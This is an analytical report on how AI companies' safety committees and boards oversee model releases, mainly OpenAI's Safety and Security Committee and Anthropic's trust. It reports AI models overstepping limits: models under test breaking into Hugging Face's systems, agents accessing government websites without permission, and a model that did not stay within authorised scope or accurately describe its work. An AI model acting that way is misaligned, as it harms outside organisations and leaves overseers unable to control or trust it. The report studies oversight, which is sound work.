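To judge a management group's authority, outsiders need its terms of reference and the company's rules on delegation. Google could list the positions represented on the Launch Review forum, confirm whether the forum is the framework's "governance function" and explain who can overrule it. Microsoft could list the officers who approve deployments and state how far down the company they may delegate that power. G42 could state whether its Frontier AI Governance Board must agree to a release or only refers problems to the executives.

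Developers report on internal deployment separately. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The summaries could show that a company had examined the risk, but they would identify who allowed the internal use only if the company chose to include that.

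Even a complete charter shows only what a body is entitled to do. An outsider checking whether the company follows it would need a dated record of an actual release, showing when the body received the test results, what it decided and when the model launched. The company could publish the dates without the technical details, and they would be enough to show whether the body voted before the launch or learned of it afterwards.

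## Whether these bodies have stopped or delayed anything

No frontier developer appears to have published a dated record of a governance body delaying or stopping a model, so the evidence comes from court testimony, company statements and press reports. Testimony is the strongest of these because lying under oath is a crime, but witnesses answer only what the lawyers ask. Companies choose which facts to announce, and reporters often rely on anonymous sources.

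### Two formal requests for a delay

The most direct account is still Zico Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. He said that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had formally requested two delays and caused many others by asking for information. He testified on 12 May 2026, according to the transcript cited by Not For Private Gain. Lopatto and Field (2026), who reported live on the trial, also recorded the two formal requests.

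The committee's questions may therefore have delayed more releases than its formal requests did. But these delays are weaker evidence that the committee resisted management, because a launch can slip while staff look for a missing test result even if nobody on the committee doubts the model.

The names of the two models, the dates of the requests and the length of the delays are not public. It is also unclear whether management already wanted more time. The requests must have come between May 2024, when OpenAI created the committee, and Kolter's testimony two years later. They came before the Hugging Face attack and the pauses that followed, so they do not show what the committee did about either.

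One known delay in that period came in July 2025, when Sam Altman postponed a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish, saying the team needed more time to test "high-risk areas". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes OpenAI's head of research, Aidan Clark, explaining that "This one can't be deprecated", meaning the company could not withdraw it later. No public evidence connects this delay to the committee, though a safety committee might well have asked for one like it.

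It is also hard to say whether two requests is a lot. Gomez and colleagues reported an interval of about 110 days between major model releases for the industry. At that rate, OpenAI would have released five or six major models between September 2024, when the committee gained the authority to delay releases, and May 2026. Two delays would have affected about a third of those. If the committee also reviewed dozens of smaller releases, the share would be much lower.

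Kolter had some interest in the answer, since he was describing his own committee and its activity helped OpenAI's defence. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with Altman because Musk had sued too late. The jury therefore did not have to decide whether Kolter's account was complete.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

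Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Kolter's committee can halt a release, but the important decisions in this case were whether to keep testing, and much more junior people made at least one of them.

Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The reporters saw the messages, so this account is stronger than one based only on anonymous interviews.

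OpenAI described later warnings in a technical report on 26 August. The table combines details from Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* and from Not For Private Gain, which both draw on that report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What happened next | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw that models under test had reached the open internet | Testing continued | Unknown |
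| 27 June | Staff responding to an alert linked suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation | They advised that stopping it "was not required" | The responders |
| 4 July | The models' activity crashed an internal server | OpenAI patched the server and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July | Unknown |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* confirms that the June alert did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI conceded in its report that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner, but said this was clear only in hindsight. That caveat is fair for the team that noticed the first signs in May, but less convincing for July, when the company restarted the tests despite several warnings.

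Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. These accounts do not establish that Brockman or Stuckey decided to continue this evaluation or knew about the June alert.

Another decision came before any of the alerts, when OpenAI left the model that escaped unmonitored because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. That technical estimate in effect settled a major safety question, and there is no public sign that anyone asked the committee to check the estimate. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that monitoring is now mandatory for the company's most capable training runs.

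### When the committee knew, and what it did

The earliest public evidence that the committee knew of the attack is a blog post from 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. In it, DoControl, a security software company, wrote that OpenAI was regularly briefing the committee on its new controls and their effects. The post appeared about eight weeks after the first warning in the table and 26 days after the June alert, but the committee may have known of the attack much earlier.

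Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until several days after the attack, and began talking to Hugging Face around 20 July. Management could not have told the committee about the attack before it knew, but staff already had the earlier warnings.

In a statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) promised a thorough review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". A spokesperson repeated this on 24 July, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Both are company statements, and OpenAI did not say in either whether the committee set the questions, interviewed staff or only read the results.

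Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page study therefore starts on the day the evaluations resumed, after the May sighting and the June advice. If the committee approved those dates, it accepted an outside review that would not examine why staff had kept testing after the earlier warnings. If management chose the dates alone, the committee's oversight was weaker than the term "oversight" implies.

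OpenAI's own report covers a longer period but does not fill this gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that it leaves out the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether the responders in June lacked information, misjudged it or felt pressure to keep to a schedule. OpenAI says the report focuses on technical lessons and that it was separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave during training. That review would be the natural place to explain the June decision.

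Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had worked on the investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was METR's technical contact at the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, and it has not linked the dismissals to METR or the attack. The public evidence doesn't show who is right. But if staff come to believe they can be fired for speaking frankly with reviewers, the committee will probably hear fewer warnings too.

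### Who paused training and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI slowed or stopped several projects in the two months after the attack, and these decisions look more like an effective check. On 7 August it announced that it would slow development of Astra because its tests could not rule out critical hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required this. A White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily, which suggests that the government did not order the delay. The framework, a written rule, may have done more to slow Astra than any committee.

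In a broader announcement on 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI wrote in its post about the new controls that a "significant number" of Astra workloads would stay paused until they met stricter security requirements, and that safety work would move to the new systems first.

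The new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for some training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). This extra computing is a good reason to think the pause was more than publicity. Fortune also quotes OpenAI saying the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". According to Constantin, chief scientist Pachocki explained the decisions.

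In late September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". A few days later it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the delay to concerns the company's researchers raised.

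Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was withheld because, though more persistent than earlier models, it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or describe its work to them well enough. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". The public accounts do not make clear who set that bar or who decided the model had missed it.

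None of these accounts credits the Safety and Security Committee. Management may have made the decisions itself, on its staff's advice. Alternatively, the committee may have demanded some of them in private, or managers may have acted because they expected it to object. OpenAI's silence slightly favours the first explanation, since it had mentioned the committee in July, but this is weak evidence because the committee treats its proceedings as confidential.

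Management also had other reasons for caution in September. The company had just admitted to further incidents, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after it announced it was withholding the model. A chief executive could sensibly delay a launch in those circumstances even without a safety committee.

### A joint board that Microsoft bypassed

The best-documented failure of a release board is an older case involving Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve new models before either company released them. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, before the board had evaluated it.

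After a former OpenAI employee described the tests to The New York Times in 2024, Microsoft first denied that they had used GPT-4. It later acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. The evidence for the main claim is unusually strong for this field because it includes sworn testimony and Microsoft's reluctant admission.

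Campbell did not think the model was very dangerous. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she argued companies need "to set strong precedents" while the stakes are low. Her argument is sensible, because a company that skips reviews of harmless models gets no practice in waiting for the review of a dangerous one. The case also shows a weakness of joint boards. Microsoft already had the model, so the board depended on Microsoft's willingness to wait.

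Musk's lawyer made a similar accusation about GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, contending that Altman had released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance, said a board could not accept such conduct, according to Piedmont Exedra. But Schizer was assuming the lawyer's account was accurate, so his answer is not evidence that it was.

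### Anthropic's pauses and an outside stop

In August 2026, Anthropic also announced that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations run by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations during tests. The decision is known from the company's own statement, and there is no public sign that the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the board's safety committee ordered it.

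Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in mid-August that both companies were slowing some releases or giving selected partners access first, but that "neither is stopping". An executive can make a limited pause like this without a board vote, so it is hard to use as evidence about the board.

In the clearest case of someone outside a company taking a model offline, US government export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 unavailable for 18 days in June, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* mentions in passing. Anthropic then restored the model with a filter that blocked one technique for finding software vulnerabilities. Unlike the pauses, this stop did not depend on the company judging its own model too risky.

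### Why few vetoes prove little

The number of vetoes a committee issues can overstate or understate its influence. If staff know that a committee will refuse an unsafe model, they may fix or drop it before the committee sees it, leaving nothing to veto. A captive committee, one that does what management wants, will also issue no vetoes. The table compares three hypothetical versions of Halden AI's committee, each at a company where staff plan to launch ten models in a year, three of them unsafe.

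| Committee | Unsafe models staff fix first | Vetoes | Unsafe models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feared by staff | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent, but staff do not anticipate its objections | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Captive | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The best and worst committees in the table have the same number of vetoes, and an outsider can learn little from a year without one. Suppose an outsider thinks Halden's committee is equally likely to be feared or captive. If a feared committee goes a year without a veto 80% of the time and a captive one does so 98% of the time, a year without a veto raises the chance that the committee is captive only from 50% to about 55% (0.98 / (0.98 + 0.80)).

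A veto would be much more informative. On the same invented figures, a single veto would raise the chance that the committee is feared to about 91%, assuming that captive committees almost never issue one. But a captive committee might veto a model that management already wanted to postpone, because citing a safety concern looks better than admitting the model isn't ready. If captive committees did this in 10% of years, the chance would fall to about 67%.

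Kolter's testimony is hard to interpret for the same reason. The two formal requests suggest that OpenAI's committee does sometimes intervene. But the lack of pushback he described could mean that managers respect the committee or that it asks only for delays they can easily accept. A request that managers had resisted and then obeyed would be better evidence of the committee's power.

Approvals are just as ambiguous. In February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without some of the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could work independently for long periods, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had judged that this one could not. The company also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability, according to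 Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026). The group's agreement alone doesn't show whether it made an honest judgement on imperfect evidence or accepted the answer that allowed the launch.

### Records that would separate the two

The useful records are the ones people made before they knew how a decision would turn out. The next table shows which records each kind of committee would probably leave.

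| Record | Feared committee | Captive committee |
|---|---|---|
| Early test reports and launch plans | Staff add tests or safeguards because they expect the committee to ask for them | Staff rarely mention the committee |
| Minutes and votes | Members ask questions that management did not suggest, and sometimes disagree | Members approve papers as submitted |
| Planned and actual launch dates | Some launches move against management's wishes | Launches move only when management wants more time |
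| Staff warnings | Serious warnings reach the committee while it can still act | Warnings stop with managers |

Early drafts would be the best evidence of a committee's influence, because a committee that staff fear has much of its effect before it meets. An email in which an engineer writes that the committee will never accept a launch without another test would be better evidence than a year of unanimous votes. In the messages that Frenkel and colleagues saw, executives worried about the release schedule, which suggests the committee lacked this influence, though that is only one exchange.

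No single record would be enough to show whether a body had stopped or delayed a release, because launches slip for many reasons and a company could edit minutes it expected to publish. Comparing the records would make it harder for a company to give a false impression. If the minutes show a long debate about a model's hacking tests but the draft reports never changed and the launch happened on the planned day, the debate probably had little effect.

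Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee used its powers, what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack, and what it did in response to earlier incidents. OpenAI could include this in the annual public report on its mission, which its agreements with the two attorneys general require. The agreements also provide for regular meetings with their offices, so officials could ask for the committee's minutes privately if OpenAI considered them too sensitive to publish.

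Lawsuits are another way to get these records. Kolter, after all, discussed the committee's delays only in court. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could produce documents as well as testimony, since each side in a civil case can normally demand relevant records from the other. A judge may keep some of those records sealed.

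## Whether overseers are independent, informed and staffed

Outsiders can't tell how hard OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee pushes management until the company's minutes or emails become public. They can find out more about who sits on the committee, how its members learn of problems and who helps them. To refuse a launch that ought to be stopped, a member has to be willing to do so, hear about the danger in time, and have enough expert help to challenge the company's staff.

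### Ties to management, money and customers

The committee is fairly independent of management. Altman left it in 2024, and none of its known members works for the company. Independence from financial and customer interests is more difficult. A director who owns shares in OpenAI or one of its suppliers may lose money if the company slows down. A director whose own firm buys OpenAI's models may want new ones early or be reluctant to quarrel with an important supplier.

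The memorandum with California requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the board decide whether an outside interest disqualifies someone. OpenAI's *Our structure* described every director of the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, as independent except Altman. Not For Private Gain, which takes a stricter view, found that six of the ten people on the Foundation's board in early September 2026 had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

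The table adds Paul Christiano, who joined soon afterwards, and assumes that the committee has not otherwise changed since November 2025.

| Director | Board seats | On the safety committee? | Business ties listed by Not For Private Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Foundation and company | No | Chief executive; invests in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Bret Taylor | Chairs both | No | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
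| Adam D'Angelo | Foundation and company | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Foundation and company | No | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
| David Vélez | Foundation and company | No | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Foundation and company | No | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Foundation and company | No | None |
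| Paul Nakasone | Foundation and company | Yes | None |
| Nicole Seligman | Foundation and company | Yes | None |
| Zico Kolter | Foundation only | Chair | None |
| Paul Christiano | Foundation only | Yes | Joined too late for the list |

On this evidence, the committee has fewer commercial ties than the board that created it, though D'Angelo is the exception. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics published in late October 2026, adds that he, Altman and Greg Brockman held shares in the chip maker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. A shareholder in a chip supplier has a personal reason to dislike a long pause in training, but nothing public suggests that this has affected D'Angelo's votes.

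Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, links their appointments to a possible IPO in 2027. Their firms are OpenAI customers, but this does not clearly bias them towards early launches, since a bank would suffer badly if a new model helped criminals break into its systems. Taylor's and D'Angelo's ties are probably more of a problem because their companies sell products that depend on OpenAI's models.

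Even a director with no investments would be responsible for a charity whose wealth depends on OpenAI's share price. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and Not For Private Gain puts the stake at close to $200 billion by September 2026. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Directors could sincerely believe that a faster launch would pay for more medical research. The memorandum tells them to ignore the financial interests of stockholders, who include the Foundation, when making safety decisions, but they may find this hard.

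### Nine people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says it chose this arrangement so that the mission and commercial success advance together, and "to avoid fragmented governance". The second reason has some force, because directors who serve on both boards know what the company is planning, while a separate nonprofit board might learn of a launch only when the public did.

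The drawback of having directors sit on both boards is divided loyalty. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals would have. But she thinks that for these directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The overlap affects the committee and the full board differently. If the committee has five members and decides by majority vote, Kolter and Christiano need one more vote to halt a release. On the Foundation's board of eleven, they would need four more, all from directors who also serve the company. They might therefore win a committee vote on a particular model but fail to stop the board from later narrowing the committee's remit.

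OpenAI must train these directors once a year on their duties to each board. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training, so a company employee helps teach the nonprofit's directors how to supervise the company. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition of advocacy groups asked California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, in May 2026 to evaluate whether the structure protects well enough against conflicts. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to disclose how directors handle these conflicts in practice and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer.

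### Christiano and the second nonprofit-only seat

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring, until late October 2026, to have a second director who, like Kolter, serves only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain's September report found no such director, but Christiano's appointment, announced on 9 September, has made that finding out of date. The OpenAI Foundation put him on its board and on the Safety and Security Committee, and he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

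OpenAI has therefore met the requirement as written, about seven weeks early. *OpenAI Report Card* agrees, although it calls the appointment the bare minimum. Neither attorney general appears to have confirmed it publicly.

OpenAI's *Our structure* had stated that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which suggests that an existing director would leave the company's board. That would have cut the overlap from nine people to eight. OpenAI instead added a newcomer, which left the overlap at nine but gave the committee a specialist it might not otherwise have had.

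From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing centre, and will keep that job while he serves on OpenAI's committee.

His recusals apply to the government job, where he will stay out of everything related to OpenAI and all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. They protect the government's tests from his loyalty to OpenAI, but do not stop him from judging OpenAI's models on the committee. The testing centre also loses his help with evaluations, which he had worked on there.

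Christiano is unlikely to approve launches out of habit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, figures he calls subjective. He also writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

*OpenAI Report Card* suggests that OpenAI appointed him for publicity, because the appointment came during the uproar after the Hugging Face attack. That is plausible, but the company's motive is weak evidence of how he will vote. Neither the announcement nor his statement mentions whether he still has a financial interest in OpenAI from his years there. He wants developers to be judged by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his appointment proves little until outsiders can see what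 the committee does.

### How bad news could reach the committee

Kolter has the right to attend the company's board meetings and see its directors' safety material, but that is little help if management has kept bad news from the directors too. Christiano can now attend as well, though it is unclear from the announcement whether he is entitled to the same material.

Sometimes management does not know either. OpenAI's managers did not realise for several days that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so the committee could have learned of the attack earlier only if someone had noticed the warning signs and reported them to it directly.

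OpenAI could disclose how many of the 80-odd losses of control alleged in California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* were reported to the committee, and how quickly. Outsiders would learn more from that than from another description of the committee's reporting rights. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. That is weak evidence about what the committee sees, since companies often resist an opponent's demands for documents while telling their own directors more. The suit names both OpenAI and the Foundation as defendants, so the Foundation's directors have a new reason to find out what managers knew.

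Overseers can also get information from whistleblowers. Under California's SB 53, employees who work on catastrophic risks can make reports anonymously, and directors must receive these reports every three months. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing does not receive the report that accuses them. At OpenAI, all other reports would go to the company's directors, and Kolter should see them because he is entitled to the directors' safety material.

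Three months is nearly as long as the usual gap between major models. An engineer could report a badly run test in the first week of a quarter, and the directors might not read the report until the model was on sale. The law sets only a minimum, so OpenAI could send urgent reports to the committee the same day. It could also let staff write to the committee's own lawyer without going through a company department.

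Staff will use such a channel only if they think it is safe. The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 raised this problem in an open letter to the committee and two other bodies. They could write to the committee without a manager's approval, but they had already lost their jobs. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals and the company's messages about them have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They add that if conduct that was normal last month can now get someone fired, everyone has to guess what OpenAI allows. This is one side's account of a disputed dismissal, but whoever is right, the committee has reason to ask the remaining staff whether they would still report a problem.

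Outside assessors might hear things that employees would not put in a formal report. Apollo Research, one of the four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is sending six people for four months. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can publish that fact and explain how the refusal limits its findings. The rule may keep a worried engineer's remark out of the public report. It would do less harm if Apollo could take the remark directly to the committee before a launch and ask it to investigate.

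### Part-time directors and their helpers

Overseers need time to study the information they receive. The committee's members are all part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to help them or the rest of the nonprofit supervise the company.

If each of five members gave the committee two days a month, they would have only 120 working days a year between them. The sample audit plan by Gomez and colleagues allots 100 days to a company's hacking evaluations alone. Somebody has to read the evidence closely enough to notice what is missing, even if the members don't have to repeat the auditors' work.

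The memorandum obliges the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources that its mission reasonably requires. The contract setting out this support is secret. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the ones it has announced mostly work on grants and general operations. By September it still had no chief executive. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this commitment. That caution is appropriate because the company could be lending the committee staff without announcing it.

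When asked in *Musk v. Altman* whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objects that this ignores the nonprofit's duty to supervise the company. The question was about research, so Taylor may not have meant to describe the committee's work. But he chairs both boards, and his answer suggests he thinks of safety mainly as the company's job.

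An engineer borrowed from the company can find a test log in minutes, but she may hesitate to criticise managers who will decide her next promotion. If the Foundation hired a few analysts and a lawyer itself, they would be slower at first but freer to disagree. The Foundation could easily afford them, since it planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026.

Christiano's appointment is the clearest improvement since the critics first raised the issue in November 2025. He and Kolter, who runs a university machine learning department, can both question a technical report without much help. But Christiano is one more part-time member with another job.

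The memorandum requires OpenAI to publish an annual report on its mission, and the company could answer the criticism there. Not For Private Gain has asked it to include figures for the committee's staff, money and access to OpenAI's technology, so outsiders can follow them from year to year. OpenAI's first year under the memorandum ended in late October 2026, and no report appears to have come out by early December.

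### What banks had to do, and what it achieved

American bank regulators set such arrangements by rule. Under the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY, as revised in 2019, a bank's parent company with at least $50 billion in assets must have a risk committee on its board. An independent director must chair the committee, and at least one member must have experience managing risk at large, complex firms. The committee must meet at least quarterly and keep records of its decisions.

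Parent companies with $100 billion or more in assets face stricter rules. Risk must be the committee's only job, and the chief risk officer must report directly to both the committee and the chief executive. Vince knows these rules firsthand because BNY is large enough for them to apply. OpenAI's committee can halt a product's release, a power these rules do not give a bank's committee. But it has no known equivalent of the chief risk officer, a senior executive who runs a department and is legally required to report to the committee.

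The best-known evidence that such arrangements help is *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), by the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli. They studied just over 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010, and scored each one on how strong and independent its risk management was. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer who ranked among its top executives and earned a large salary relative to the chief executive's, and if its board's risk committee was experienced and met often.

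Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and better profits and share returns. They also had lower "tail risk", which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

The study does not prove that the risk managers caused the difference. Banks chose their own arrangements for almost all of the period, so a cautious bank might have paid its risk officer well and also avoided bad mortgages, which it might have done without her. Ellul and Yerramilli could compare a bank with itself over time, which removes differences that never change, but a new chief executive could change the bank's lending and its risk department together. The data also come almost entirely from before the Federal Reserve's rule,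 so they support the practices it requires more than the rule itself, because a bank that is forced to appoint a risk officer may ignore her advice.

The result only partly applies to AI developers. It supports the idea that a risk specialist needs seniority and a direct line to the board, since an executive who is not listened to is unlikely to stop a release. Most developers have not described anyone in such a role, and even if they had, seven or eight companies would be far too few for a similar statistical study. Banks also had decades of data on bad loans, while an AI developer may have to judge a danger that has never occurred.

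The measure of success also differs. Ellul and Yerramilli counted losses to banks and their shareholders, who had reason to welcome better risk management once the crisis came. Most of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on outsiders, so a risk officer at a developer would often have to argue against the shareholders' interests. The banking data do not show how well she would do.

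## How to classify a body: a test and five worked cases

Bank examiners can check a bank's risk committee against a written rule. AI developers have no comparable rule, and people who disagree about oversight look for different things, such as vetoes, appointments, audits, expert advice or laws. The eight questions below combine these into one test. The test is not an established standard, and nobody has checked whether it predicts which bodies will stop a dangerous release.

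### The eight questions

1. Which decision is at issue? A body may have a veto over public release and no say over internal use, so the reader has to pick one decision and start again for the next.
2. Who decides if the body does nothing? Either the action has to wait for the body, or an executive can go ahead without it.
3. What can the body do? It might refuse, halt, delay for 14 days, require a change, replace a director or only recommend.
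4. Who can override it? A committee that only the full board can overrule has power over management. A committee that the chief executive can overrule does not.
5. Who can change its powers or members? It also matters how fast they can do so and whether anyone outside the company has to agree.
6. What does it see, and when? A complete file is of little use if it arrives after the launch.
7. Whom do its members depend on? They may owe their jobs, seats or income to the people they supervise, or own shares that would fall if a launch slipped.
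8. What has it done? Dated votes, delays and objections are the best evidence.

### How to read the answers

The first four answers show whether the body can bind the company on the chosen decision or only advise it. If the action needs the body's agreement, the body has an approval right. If the action goes ahead by default but the body can halt it, the body has a weaker kind of blocking power. If the person who wants the action can overrule the body, the body is advisory, whatever the company calls it. If the body can only replace the people who decide, it has appointment power, which is a separate class because it may take effect too late to stop the launch.

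The fifth answer shows how durable the power is. The last three show whether the members are likely to use it.

Often the evidence doesn't answer every question in the test. A reader should then credit the body with the greatest power that the evidence establishes and note what is unknown. A committee may have a veto that the company hasn't disclosed, but nobody should rely on it until the company shows that it exists.

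Adding up the answers would hide the most important difference between bodies. Suppose each of the last seven answers is scored from 0 to 10. An outside expert council might get 0 for each of questions two to four, then 8 for durability, 9 for information, 10 for independence and 8 for its record, for a total of 35. A committee of the chief executive's friends with a veto might get 10, 10 and 8 for questions two to four, then 3, 2, 1 and 1 for the rest, which also makes 35. Only the committee could stop a dangerous launch, but it would probably never try, whereas the council would object. Multiplying the scores would give the council zero, but nobody could tell from the result what to fix.

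### Five bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the hardest of the five bodies to classify because it has two kinds of power. The better known is choosing most of the company's directors. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes the other, which comes from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final judgement on a model's risk assessment and the plans that follow from it. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks other developers' models already pose, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

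In that situation, the trust has a veto regardless of how its directors vote. The rule also reverses the effect of a three-to-three tie on the board. A tie lets a launch go ahead when directors have to vote to stop it, but blocks the launch when they have to approve a report.

The rule's weak point is that somebody has to decide when it applies, by judging whether the argument relies "heavily" on other developers. If the executives make that judgement, they could avoid both votes by basing the argument on the model's safeguards instead. Sharma thinks investors should ask who makes sure the company gets the required approvals before it proceeds.

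The tables apply the test to the public release of a major model. "Not public" means that nobody appears to have published an answer.

| Body | If it does nothing | What it can do | Who can override it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Not public | Halt a release or require safeguards | Not management; whether the nonprofit's board can is not public | Blocking power; approval right unproven |
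| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designee decides | Recommend | The chief executive or a designee | Advisory |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Two executives decide, unless the case relies heavily on other developers' risks | Elect and remove most directors; approve or refuse some Risk Reports | On directors, perhaps the founders and employees together; on Risk Reports, not public | Appointment power, with an approval right in one situation |
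| Anthropic's board safety and risk committee | Two executives normally decide | Help oversee model safety; exact powers not public | Not public | No power beyond advice established |
| OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | OpenAI's management decides | Advise and ask questions | OpenAI's management | Advisory |

The remaining answers concern how long each power will last and how likely the members are to use it.

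| Body | Who can change its powers or members | What it sees, and when | Whom its members depend on | What it has done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board, with notice to California of material changes | Briefings on major releases; timing not public | Three of its five known members also sit on the company's board, and one of them runs a major customer | Formally requested two delays |
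| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Test and safeguard reports, though leadership may decide before it finishes | The executives whose decisions it reviews | Judged that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need certain safeguards; refusals not public |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees choose their successors; changing the structure takes several parties | Risk Reports that need its approval; other access not public | Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic | Chose a majority of the board; effect on releases not public |
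| Anthropic's board safety and risk committee | Ordinarily the full board | Not public | At least one of its two members owes his seat to the trust | Not public |
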